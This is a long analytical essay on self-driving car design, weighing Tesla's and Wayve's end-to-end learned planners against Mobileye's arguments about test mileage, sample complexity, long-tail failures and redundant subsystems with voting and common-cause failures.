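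Reinforcement learning needs a simulator because real cars can't be crashed for training, and companies increasingly use learned world models as simulators. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) explains the method as a reversal of the planner's task. The planner takes in camera video and outputs an action. The world model takes in past video and an action, and outputs the video that the cameras would record next. When the two are connected in a loop, the planner can drive through a world that the world model generates. The world model's training data does not have to show good driving, because the model must also learn what follows from bad driving.

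Tesla's model generates video for eight cameras at once and can continue for several minutes. According to Elluswamy, engineers use it to rerun old failures, such as a car passing too close to a pedestrian, with new software. They can also alter a recorded scene so that another car cuts in. Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, tried the idea on a much smaller scale in 2018. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalls in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the network had 100,000 parameters and simulated a road image of only 30 by 3 pixels. Wayve used it to train a planner by reinforcement learning. The company's current model, GAIA, simulates several cameras and other sensors.

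World models have two other uses. WoTE, a research system, uses one to predict the consequences of several candidate paths while the car drives, then selects among them. A world model can also help a network learn more from its training data. In NVIDIA's simple network, each example contains almost 600,000 input pixels but only 15 recorded points to learn from. If the network must also predict how the scene will develop, it gets a much richer training signal from the same recording. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) studies how this extra signal affects how much a model gains from more data.

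Testing a planner in a world model can miss failures if both were trained on the same data. Elluswamy says Tesla trains its simulator on the same dataset as its planner. If that dataset lacks a type of accident, the planner may handle it badly and the simulator may also depict it wrongly. Recombining familiar elements, such as adding a cut-in to an ordinary highway scene, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

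The remaining remedy is to select data more carefully. In NVIDIA's dataset, 91.8 percent of the driving is lane keeping, 5.2 percent is turns and 3 percent is lane changes, and dangerous moments are much rarer than any of these. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet produces 500 years of driving data a day, far more than the company can store. Tesla therefore selects data using triggers that pick out unusual scenes, small networks that detect particular situations, and comparisons between the model's predictions and what happened. Kendall describes a similar process at Wayve, which looks for anomalies and for scenes where its planner performs poorly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones.

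### The case made by Tesla and Wayve

Elluswamy mainly argues that good driving involves judgements too subtle to write down. In one of his examples, a Tesla on a two-way road steers around a large puddle by entering the oncoming lane, which is usually a bad idea, but here the road ahead is visibly empty. In another, one car waits for the last of several chickens to cross the road, while a different car backs up and goes around geese that are standing still. "Codifying human values is really difficult," he says, and he prefers to learn them from data.

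These are good arguments against hand-written planners but weaker ones against a safety specification, which does not have to decide whether a puddle is worth avoiding. With the values used earlier, RSS would allow a car at 50 km/h to use the oncoming lane as long as any approaching car at the same speed was more than about 120 metres away. The learned planner could decide whether to avoid the puddle, and a safety layer could check the distance.

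Elluswamy also claims that learned planners can anticipate danger earlier. He shows a highway scene in which a car ahead loses control, hits a barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla began to brake at roughly 4 m/s² before the other car hit the barrier. If the gap was still safe at that moment, RSS would not yet have required braking. The example shows a real advantage of learning, because a list of minimum distances does not include the knowledge that a spinning car may bounce back. But Tesla chose the scene, and one success doesn't show how often the system misses such cues or brakes unnecessarily.

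Advocates add that a learned planner transfers easily to new places. Elluswamy says in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that Tesla had "literally zero China data" when it first shipped the software there. Kendall tells Sequoia Capital that Wayve let journalists ride in a Nissan in Tokyo four months after it first drove in the city or worked with that vehicle. He contrasts Wayve with companies that must first map each city in detail. If these accounts are accurate, they are impressive evidence of general driving ability. But a car can handle ordinary streets in a new city and still fail in a situation that occurs once in a million kilometres, which a short demonstration is very unlikely to include.

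Kendall also rejects hybrids of learned and rule-based driving, which he says often combine "the worst of both worlds" or add cost and complexity. This criticism is partly justified for systems in which two complete planners compete for control. It applies less to a safety layer that rarely intervenes, although an error in the sensing state could still make such a layer brake unnecessarily.

### The bitter lesson

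Many advocates see driving as the latest example of a pattern that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess programs that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition and computer vision, learned statistical models replaced hand-designed ones.

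Sutton argues that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed. Building their own knowledge into a system is satisfying and brings quick improvements, but progress later levels off, and the added structure makes it harder to benefit from more computation. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods that can find and represent the world's complexity, not their own discoveries about it. He considers search and learning the two methods that can scale without limit.

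Advocates apply this directly to driving. In his list of reasons for end-to-end learning, reproduced by qwagrox, Elluswamy places the approach "on the correct side of scaling" with respect to the bitter lesson. George Hotz, founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, argues in *where the bitter lesson ends* (geohot, 2024) that since people learn about cones from experience, "there shouldn't be any reference to traffic cones in your codebase". Kendall sees the same development in driving that has already happened in language and games.

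How much the "bitter lesson" supports end-to-end driving depends on how one reads it. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods based on human knowledge have historically lost to methods based on computation. The soft reading gives reasonable grounds to expect learned planners to outperform hand-written ones. The hard reading fits current driving systems badly. They learn mainly by imitating people, so they still depend on human knowledge, which now comes from recordings of driving instead of hand-written code.

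The chess programs in Sutton's examples stopped relying on human strategy but kept the rules of chess, which exactly define legal moves and checkmate. Driving has no equally exact definition of success. RSS is closer to a partial rulebook than to advice on how to play, and Sutton's examples give no reason to expect that a system can do without a rulebook. Chess programs could also lose millions of practice games without harming anyone, whereas mistakes on the road can injure people.

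There is a related dispute about which structure counts as human knowledge. Brown University (2026) published a reply to a post that had called three-dimensional representations "hand-crafted". The reply argues that three-dimensional space is a measurable physical property of the world, unlike a grammar that linguists devise. The same argument defends the distances and speeds in the RSS formulas. The assumed response times and the rules about who must give way need a different defence, which is that they are social choices that more computation would not settle.

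### Scaling results for driving

Sutton's essay predicts that performance will keep improving as computation grows. The most detailed published test of this prediction for driving is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Waymo trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving by its safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of history to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users.

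The prediction error fell approximately as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation reduced it by a similar proportion. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of computation C, the ideal model size grew as C^0.63 and the ideal number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the ideal model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The smaller size helps carmakers because the model has to run on a computer in the car.

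The researchers then tested the models as planners in 30-second closed-loop simulations, counting a failure if the planner caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures also fell approximately as a power law as training computation grew. Elluswamy, by contrast, warns that excellent open-loop results may not translate into good driving. The finding and the warning can both be right, because Baniodeh and colleagues compared only larger and smaller versions of one simple design. They suggest that earlier studies found a poor match between open-loop and closed-loop results because those studies compared designs that differed in many ways at once.

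This is strong evidence that more data and computation improve learned planners, but it does not show that removing the interfaces helps. The models received the positions, speeds and sizes of road users, together with road lines and traffic lights, so their input was a sensing state rather than camera images. The results would therefore apply equally to a modular stack with a learned planner.

The improvement may also be approaching a limit. A power law with a constant added, L(C) = aC^b + L_∞, where b is negative, fitted the prediction error much better than a pure power law. In this formula, the error never falls below L_∞, however much computation C increases. Some of this minimum error may reflect the unpredictability of traffic. Baniodeh and colleagues also mention the limited dataset, repeated training on the same examples and information lost at the interface with perception. If the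 interface causes much of the error, that would support the end-to-end argument, but they do not establish how much it contributes.

In its study, NVIDIA trained two camera-based networks on datasets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. The larger network improved faster once there was a lot of data. *DriveVLA-W0* summarises the gains as roughly log-linear in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, so each of the nine doublings brought a similar improvement. Repeating the total gain at the same rate would take nine more doublings, to about 4.2 million hours. Tesla's claimed 500 years of driving a day is about 4.4 million hours, so the largest fleets could in principle supply that much in a day, although most of it would be uneventful.

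None of these curves gives a crash rate. Waymo's researchers chose simulated scenes that were interesting and diverse, and they counted excessive caution as a failure alongside collisions, so their totals don't translate into failures per hour on the road. A planner could also improve steadily and remain far from the RSS designers' target of one death per billion hours. If each tenfold increase in computation halved failures, reducing them by a factor of 1,000 would take ten such increases, or ten billion times the computation.

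Mobileye makes a related statistical argument against relying on a single learned network. Kendall expects that unlimited training data would produce a car that can drive anywhere, but he calls that route neither economically nor technically feasible. He says Wayve "can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an architecture that stays end-to-end but lets the company build a separate case for its safety.

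## Mobileye's statistical argument against a single learned network

Kendall's view that Wayve cannot simply add more data is close to what Mobileye has argued since 2016. Mobileye claims that test driving cannot show that a car is safe enough, and that a single learned network would need an impractical amount of data to become safe enough. The claim about testing is easier to defend, but it also applies to Mobileye's own cars.

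### What test driving can show

Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a death in any hour of driving. If the hours are independent, the probability of completing m hours without a death is (1 − p)^m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2017 that for m = 1/p this probability is at least e⁻², or about 13.5 percent. When p is very small, it is close to e⁻¹, or 37 percent. A car that kills one person per 100 million hours on average therefore has a better than one-in-three chance of finishing a 100-million-hour test with no deaths, the same record as a car that never kills anyone.

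Mobileye puts the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and assumes that society will accept automated cars only if they are about a thousand times safer, which sets a target of one death per billion hours. A car that caused one death per 100 million hours would be ten times more dangerous than the target allows. To show the target rate with 95 percent confidence, a car would have to drive about three billion hours without a death, or some 90 billion miles at the average speed Mobileye assumes.

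They add that changing even one line of the planning software creates a new system that needs a new test. They don't think a simulator solves the problem either. Suppose a simulator predicts one planner's accident rate perfectly, and engineers then replace the planner. The new one makes a rare, odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't react to it as real ones would, the new planner looks safe in simulation.

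The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the safety target. Three million hours of driving without a death, or 4.7 million with one, would be enough to show with the same confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than Mobileye's figure for human drivers. In Globes' *Only Tesla and Mobileye have both autonomous vehicles and robots*, Shashua puts Waymo's fleet at 3,500 cars. If each drove ten hours a day, the fleet would complete three million hours in about three months but would take 235 years to complete three billion. Road records could therefore show that automated cars are safer than people, but could not practically show that they are a thousand times safer.

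Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based the stricter target on airbags and aviation, where they say it is the probability that a wing detaches in mid-air. They doubt that halving accidents would satisfy people after an automated car had killed a child. This is a guess about public opinion, and Waymo's service has grown to its present size without anyone showing that it meets the target.

The rule that every change restarts the test is also too strict in general. If engineers correct how a planner handles roundabouts and can confine the change, its earlier hours on highways are still useful evidence. Retraining a single network can alter how the car behaves anywhere, so this part of the argument is stronger against end-to-end driving. The mileage problem also affects modular stacks with learned perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that even collecting a billion hours of recordings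 to validate sensing would be hard, and they avoid needing that much data by multiplying the failure rates of independent subsystems.

### Why separate components might need less data

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, claim that end-to-end training can require exponentially more examples than training separate components. They begin by arguing that engineers need on the order of 1/ε examples to distinguish a system that fails with probability ε from one that fails twice as often, and that training the system probably takes several orders of magnitude more.

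They then consider a car that hits another vehicle only if it misses the vehicle (M) while the vehicle is in a dangerous position (D). The probability of both is

P(M and D) = P(D) · P(M | D)

where P(M | D) is the probability of missing a vehicle that is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this is no higher than P(M), the probability of missing a vehicle in general, because dangerous vehicles are close and easier to detect. The collision probability is then at most P(D) · P(M).

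Suppose a vehicle is in a dangerous position in one of every 1,000 recorded scenes, and the detector misses a vehicle in one of every 100,000. Both happen together at most once in 100 million scenes. Estimating the two rates separately takes a few hundred thousand scenes, while measuring the combined rate directly would take several hundred million. Each further condition for a crash, such as the radar also missing the vehicle, multiplies the gap between these two amounts of data, which is why it can grow exponentially.

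The result depends on the assumption about dangerous vehicles. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, describes a case that violates it, in which a fallen motorcyclist looks unusual and is lying directly in the car's path. If the detector missed road users in dangerous positions one time in 1,000, the combined probability in the example would be one in a million instead of one in 100 million. To check the assumption directly, engineers would need at least 100,000 dangerous scenes, which they would find among 100 million ordinary ones. The saving would disappear unless they could stage such scenes or search for them deliberately.

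The bound also includes the probability that the car fails even when every component works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this probability is close to zero and give an exploding tyre as an example of such a failure. But it also covers failures caused by anything the interfaces between components leave out, such as a ball that rolls out from behind a van.

Recent theory supports the direction of the 2016 claim more than its size. The theory covers models that reach an answer by applying the same learned step many times, so it applies to driving only by analogy. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when training shows the model every intermediate step, the number of examples it needs does not depend on the number of steps. When training shows only the final answer, the number of examples can grow with the number of steps, but at most in proportion to it.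 *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that learning from final answers can also be computationally intractable even when the single step is easy to learn.

End-to-end learning sometimes needs less data than learning each component separately. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) includes a constructed case in which a single step takes many examples to learn, but two steps in a row always give the same answer, so an end-to-end learner needs no examples. In 2016 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua claimed an exponential gap only "in some situations", but in 2024 they wrote, without that qualification, that each subsystem needs exponentially less data.

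### Bias, variance and the tractor on the shoulder

The 2024 essay restates the argument in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because a model cannot fully represent reality, as when a sensing state omits the ball. Variance is the error that arises because a model fits its training examples too closely and fails on new ones, as when a network learns to brake at a particular billboard because several recorded drivers happened to stop there.

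Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that an engineered system accepts some bias from its sensing state to reduce variance. An end-to-end network avoids that bias but needs much more data to reduce its variance. They also say that end-to-end networks have some bias because they must fit on the car's computer, and that engineers can reduce a compound AI system's bias by adding a component that bypasses the sensing state. They cite Waymo as evidence that an engineered system's bias can be small enough for a safe driverless car. This is good evidence for Waymo's lidar-centred design, but it does not show that Mobileye's camera-centred design will do as well.

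Elluswamy accepts that variance is a serious problem. In a post translated in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), he estimates that 30 seconds of camera video and other data amount to about 2 billion inputs. The network must reduce them to two outputs, the next steering and acceleration commands, without learning false correlations. Tesla tries to prevent such correlations by carefully selecting data from its fleet.

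Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate the value of a sensing state with an agricultural vehicle. Drivers often pass a tractor on the shoulder but rarely find one directly ahead. A tractor on the shoulder hardly affects how they drive, so a network trained only on their driving gets little training in recognising tractors. If the network must also list every vehicle in view, each tractor on the shoulder becomes a training example, which better prepares the network for a tractor in its lane.

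The tractor example is a strong argument for training a network on intermediate outputs, but end-to-end developers can do that too. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspected in 2024 that Tesla did, because its cars display a sensing state to the driver and the company had bought 2,000 lidars, presumably to produce accurate labels. Elluswamy has since described intermediate outputs that engineers can interpret, including a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene that takes about 220 milliseconds. The example is therefore an argument against a network trained only on steering and braking, which is not what Tesla describes.

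However, such outputs do not make the 2016 calculation apply to an end-to-end car. Engineers can measure how often the network fails to list a pedestrian, but the network may list a pedestrian correctly and still not brake, because its driving output need not depend on the list.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also dispute that end-to-end training eliminates hand-written code. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, and a network that imitates them will do the same. Tesla had to remove these examples from its training data, so the rule about stopping moved from the car's software into the code that selects the data. In later slides, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz explain that imitation favours "common & incorrect" behaviour over "rare & correct" behaviour, citing drivers who cut into queues as another example.

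Mobileye is right that someone still has to define good driving. Filtering the training data is also weaker than putting a rule in the car, because it changes what the network is likely to learn without guaranteeing that the car will come to a full stop. But Mobileye generates its own training labels automatically, with software that can contain the same kinds of bugs.

### How long it takes to remove rare failures

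In its work with carmakers, Mobileye aims for a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 10 million hours, counting failures that need a critical intervention. In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz used public data to estimate that the MTBF of Tesla's software was about 10 hours. They then assumed a car had already reached 1 million hours and asked how long it would take to improve that to 10 million.

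Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give an example in which a car mishandles 1,000 different situations, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour. Together, these situations cause one failure per million hours, so a fleet of one million cars that each drive an hour a day has one failure a day. They also assume that engineers fix each situation after it first appears and never create a new problem, and say that removing the 900 situations needed to reach the target would take around three years.

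Nine hundred days would be enough if a new failure appeared every day. But failures become rarer as engineers fix them. With N situations left, the average wait for the next one is 1,000/N days, so the total is

1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days

or more than six years.

| Situations left | MTBF | Average wait for the next failure | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million hours | 1 day | 0 |
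| 500 | 2 million hours | 2 days | 1.9 years |
| 200 | 5 million hours | 5 days | 4.4 years |
| 100 | 10 million hours | 10 days | 6.3 years |

On these assumptions, collecting failures is even slower than Mobileye claimed, but a larger fleet would collect them faster. With ten times the driving hours, the same improvement would take about 230 days. At the 4.4 million hours a day that Tesla claims for its whole fleet, it would take about 17 months, though only if the software did all the driving and someone noticed every failure.

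A further tenfold improvement, from 100 situations to 10, would take about as long as the previous one. In their 2023 essay, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had argued that each tenfold increase in MTBF is harder than the last. This would be true if some situations were much rarer than others, because the fleet would find the common ones early. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the rare cases are distributed, and that the actual distribution could be better or worse than in their example.

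The assumption that every situation must occur before engineers can fix it is probably too pessimistic. Kendall tells Sequoia Capital that a car meets something new on every trip and must be able to reason about things outside its training data. If correcting one failure also corrects fifty similar ones, the six-year estimate shrinks considerably. The assumption that a fix never causes a new failure is too optimistic.

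The calculation applies to compound AI systems as well as end-to-end driving, since engineers discover failures of both on the road. To argue for its own compound design, Mobileye would have to show that the design starts with fewer unknown failures or that engineers can correct them faster, and the example does not compare the two designs on either point.

### Transparency, controllability and the comparison with chatbots

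In 2023 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua called end-to-end driving "neither necessary nor sufficient" for self-driving cars. Besides a high mean time between failures (MTBF), they wanted regulators to be able to decide how a car balances safety against speed, and they doubted that this would be possible in every situation if a single network did the driving. They also wanted engineers to be able to correct a reproducible mistake at once without making the car worse elsewhere. As a warning, they claimed that attempts to improve OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had made it perform worse.

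Kendall replies that it was reasonable five or ten years ago to call end-to-end networks uninterpretable, but that engineers now have good tools for understanding them. He considers it naive to expect to trace every action of a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code. Elluswamy says debugging is not a major problem in practice because the network can produce intermediate outputs. He adds that a small version of a model that reasons in natural language already runs in Tesla's cars.

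These replies help an engineer find out what went wrong more than they help a regulator set a limit. A regulator who wants cars to pass parked vans at no more than 30 km/h gains little from an explanation of why the network chose 45. But a speed cap outside the network would enforce that limit without requiring the developer to divide up the rest of the system.

The point about correcting mistakes has some merit, because retraining can damage abilities that a network already had, and in an end-to-end system the damage can spread from perception to planning. Retraining Mobileye's perception networks carries the same risk on a smaller scale. The comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence about driving networks because it rests on a change in one chatbot.

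In 2024 Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also noted that ChatGPT multiplied 3,456 by 3,678 by writing a short program instead of relying on its network. They concluded that AI was moving from single networks to compound systems, and that it makes no sense to learn something engineers can calculate. This is a good reason to calculate a safe distance with a formula. It is a weaker reason for Mobileye's fixed division into sensing, planning and acting, because ChatGPT's learned model controls when the program is used, whereas a safety layer has to override the learned planner. The essays also rely on mistakes made by chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have long since surpassed those chatbots.

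### How Mobileye's position has changed

In May 2026 Mobileye shifted its argument from tools to scaling. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that a network's error is inversely proportional to a small power of the amount of data and the number of parameters. With an exponent of 0.1, reducing the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would take 10⁴⁰ times as much of both. The result is extremely sensitive to the exponent, which they take from research on language models. An exponent of 0.3 would reduce the factor to about 10¹³, which is still impractical.

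Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, try to explain why learning is so slow. In their model, 90 percent of the training examples are common situations with two equally good answers, of which the data show one at random. These examples keep pushing the network in random directions. After T examples, the useful signal from a situation with probability p has grown in proportion to pT, and the noise in proportion to √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The network can learn the situation only when the signal is at least comparable to the noise, which requires

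T ≳ 1/(d p²)

A situation that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many examples. If the rare situations also have a very long tail, the error can fall as slowly as T^(−0.1).

The derivation supports Mobileye's preference for sensing labels, because the question of whether a pedestrian is present usually has one correct answer, while a driver may have several good options. But its model is a very small network, and each rare situation has its own arbitrary answer, so learning one does not help with the others. The model therefore excludes the generalisation that Wayve and Tesla rely on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude only that collecting more data brings diminishing returns, and say that end-to-end learning could still work.

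They also argue that a high MTBF is not enough. A car that fails every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist may still have a good average, because such encounters are so rare. They therefore propose training against the worst type of situation instead of the average:

min over θ, max over s, of the average error on variations of s

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable values and s for a type of situation, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road. Mobileye's software agent Meteor looks for these types by examining failures, proposing what they have in common, searching millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, and checking whether the network fails there too. It then supplies those scenes for training. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), a second tool, Genario, generates artificial variations when there are too few real scenes.

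This resembles the way Wayve and Tesla select and vary their training scenes. It also moves more of Mobileye's engineering into data curation, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz warned in 2024 that bugs there could be harder to find. They now consider the long tail "enumerable" with the right tools. Mobileye has published examples of what Meteor finds, but the posts don't give failure rates with and without it.

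Mobileye says it now also relies on simulation to train its driving policy, through self-play among simulated road users that covers billions of simulated hours overnight. This does not contradict the 2017 objection, which concerned testing a planner in a simulator. But training has the same weakness if the planner learns to depend on reactions that real drivers do not have.

Mobileye has a large commercial stake in the dispute. It earns nearly $2 billion a year from driver-assistance systems, according to Globes, and Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reports that it will also compete for passengers. NVIDIA now offers carmakers its own end-to-end model, according to Techtime's *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*. In July 2026, two months after the essays on the long tail, Shashua told Bloomberg that "no open scientific problem" remained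 in Mobileye's software (*Mobileye Founder Stepping Down as CEO After Volatile Run*, 2026). The company's interest matters more for its assumptions about how failures are distributed, which are harder to check, than for its lemma about test mileage, which anyone can check. Tesla and Wayve have a similar interest in the opposite conclusion.

Mobileye now uses end-to-end networks. In their 2024 slides, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz said that the company's network has a branch that outputs control commands directly, which they considered acceptable as a "low MTBF redundant component". In 2025 Mobileye included end-to-end learning in its description of compound AI, and in 2026 it presented end-to-end models as components of that system. It now objects only to a car that depends entirely on one such network.

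## Mobileye's argument for redundant subsystems

Mobileye proposes building several subsystems and combining their outputs instead of relying on one network. None of them has to meet the safety target alone, because the car fails only when at least two fail together. If the failures are independent, engineers can test each subsystem on a modest amount of data and multiply the failure probabilities.

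### Three subsystems and a vote

In the 2017 proposal, three subsystems each decide whether a situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish misses, in which the car mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one, from ghosts, in which it reacts to a danger that isn't there. A ghost can also cause a crash, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may surprise the driver behind.

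Majority voting is a compromise between missing dangers and braking unnecessarily, since either error requires two of the three subsystems to be wrong. If the car braked whenever any subsystem reported danger, it would miss very little but brake unnecessarily three times as often, a drawback Shashua described in a talk covered by Driving Vision News in *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. If it braked only when all three agreed, misses would triple instead.

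If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p in any hour, the chance that the vote misses one is at most

3 c p²

The 3 is the number of possible pairs of subsystems, and c limits how strongly their errors may be linked. With c = 1, two subsystems fail together no more often than they would if they were independent, and with c = 10, they may fail together up to ten times as often. The same bound applies to ghosts, so the total bound is 6cp².

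To reach the target of 10⁻⁹ with c = 1, each subsystem can have at most about one miss and one ghost per 77,000 hours. The claim that about 100,000 hours of recordings are enough comes from this figure. With c = 100, the requirement rises to about 775,000 hours, still far less than a billion.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c is small because the sensors fail in different ways. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects well but struggle in bad weather. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they expect cameras to miss objects and lidar to report objects that aren't there, because its light reflects off particles in the air. They add that these false detections would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm. These are sensible reasons to expect different errors, but they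 do not provide a value for c.

### Separate camera and radar-lidar channels

Mobileye later organised its perception into two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. The channels "do not talk to each other", Shashua said in *An Exclusive Interview with Mobileye CEO Prof. Amnon Shashua* (Cutress, 2022), whereas many other developers combine the data from all sensors into a single sensing state. In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua compares the two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

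His essay derives a target from US road statistics. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million crashes with injuries. Assuming an average speed of 10 mph, Shashua calculates one such crash per 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, would cover half a million hours daily, so even cars ten times safer than people would have a crash every day. He therefore asks for a thousandfold improvement, or 50 million hours between failures. (The 2017 paper implies an average speed of 30 mph, which would reduce the target to about 18 million hours.)

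Two independent channels could average 50 million hours between simultaneous failures if each failed about once in 7,000 hours, because the chance of both failing in the same hour is the product of their individual chances. About 21,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate for one channel with 95 percent confidence. This fits the "tens of thousands of hours" that Mobileye's *True Redundancy* gives for validating a channel. For a system that combines its sensors early, the same page gives hundreds of millions of hours, while Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* gives millions. These two figures differ by a factor of about 100, so they are better read as illustrations than as results.

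A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two channels. Multiplying their miss rates works only if the car reacts whenever either channel reports an obstacle, and then the false alarms add up. If each channel raised a false alarm every 7,000 hours, the car would have one every 3,500. In a fact sheet, Mobileye proposes three levels of redundancy in the forward view and two elsewhere, so a majority vote would be possible only in the forward view.

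### The primary, guardian and fallback rule

Voting is also difficult when the output is a path. In an example from Mobileye, one subsystem outputs a left turn, another a right turn and the third a path straight ahead. No two agree, although more than one of the paths might be safe. Averaging them might produce an unsafe path. Estimates of where the lane runs raise the same problem, and RSS relies on these estimates to classify cars as ahead or alongside.

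Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz presented a different rule in 2024. A primary subsystem proposes a path, and a guardian judges only whether that path is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the path from a third subsystem, the fallback. There are four cases:

| Primary's path | Guardian | Path the car uses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Accepts it, correctly | Primary's | Safe, whatever the fallback proposes |
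| Safe | Rejects it, wrongly | Fallback's | Unsafe only if the fallback is also wrong |
| Unsafe | Rejects it, correctly | Fallback's | Unsafe only if the fallback is also wrong |
| Unsafe | Accepts it, wrongly | Primary's | Unsafe, even if the fallback's path is safe |

Every unsafe outcome requires two errors. If each subsystem is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of an unsafe outcome is

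ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³

which is the same as for a majority vote. For a yes-or-no decision, the two rules are identical. Suppose the camera is the primary, radar the guardian and lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar agree about braking, the car follows them, and if they disagree, the lidar has the deciding vote.

The rule makes the guardian's task easier, since checking a path is usually simpler than finding one. But the guardian needs to sense the road independently, because checking the path against the primary's sensing state would not reveal a pedestrian the primary had missed.

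BMW has used a similar design in a production car. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety case for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A "comfort channel", which combines data from all the sensors, normally drives. Separate camera, radar and lidar channels each check safety limits, and if at least two find a violation, the car switches to a fallback path. Werling and colleagues note the strong resemblance to Mobileye's rule. The BMW system shows that such a design can win regulatory approval under narrow conditions, and that a company can combine sensors for ordinary driving while keeping them separate for safety checks.

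### Failures with a common cause

Suppose three subsystems fail independently, each at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the majority decides. At least two then fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If instead 1 percent of each subsystem's failures have a cause that affects all three, that cause alone produces system failures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which voting cannot prevent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | System failures per hour | MTBF |
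|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 33 million hours |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 million hours |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 970,000 hours |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |

If 1 percent of each subsystem's failures have a common cause, the system fails more than thirty times as often as it would if all failures were independent. It then runs for only a tenth of the 10 million hours between failures that Mobileye aims for with carmakers. Improving the subsystems also helps less, because halving each one's failure rate cuts independent joint failures to a quarter but common-cause failures only to half.

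Bad weather can make subsystems fail together even if it doesn't disable every sensor. Suppose half of each subsystem's failures occur in the 1 percent of hours with heavy rain or snow, and the failures are otherwise independent. The majority then fails at a rate of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 25 times the rate for fully independent subsystems. Werling and colleagues add that rain shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery, so the car tends to see obstacles late when it needs more room to stop.

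Misses are also linked because a subsystem can miss a danger only when there is one. Werling and colleagues use the example of a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, which a car meets about once in 50 hours. If each subsystem missed one such vehicle in 1,000, it would fail at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Multiplying two of these hourly rates gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if the subsystems failed independently at each encounter, both would miss one vehicle in a million, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate is 50 times as high, so c is 50 despite the independence. Engineers can avoid the mistake of multiplying hourly rates by calculating failures per encounter, as Werling and colleagues do.

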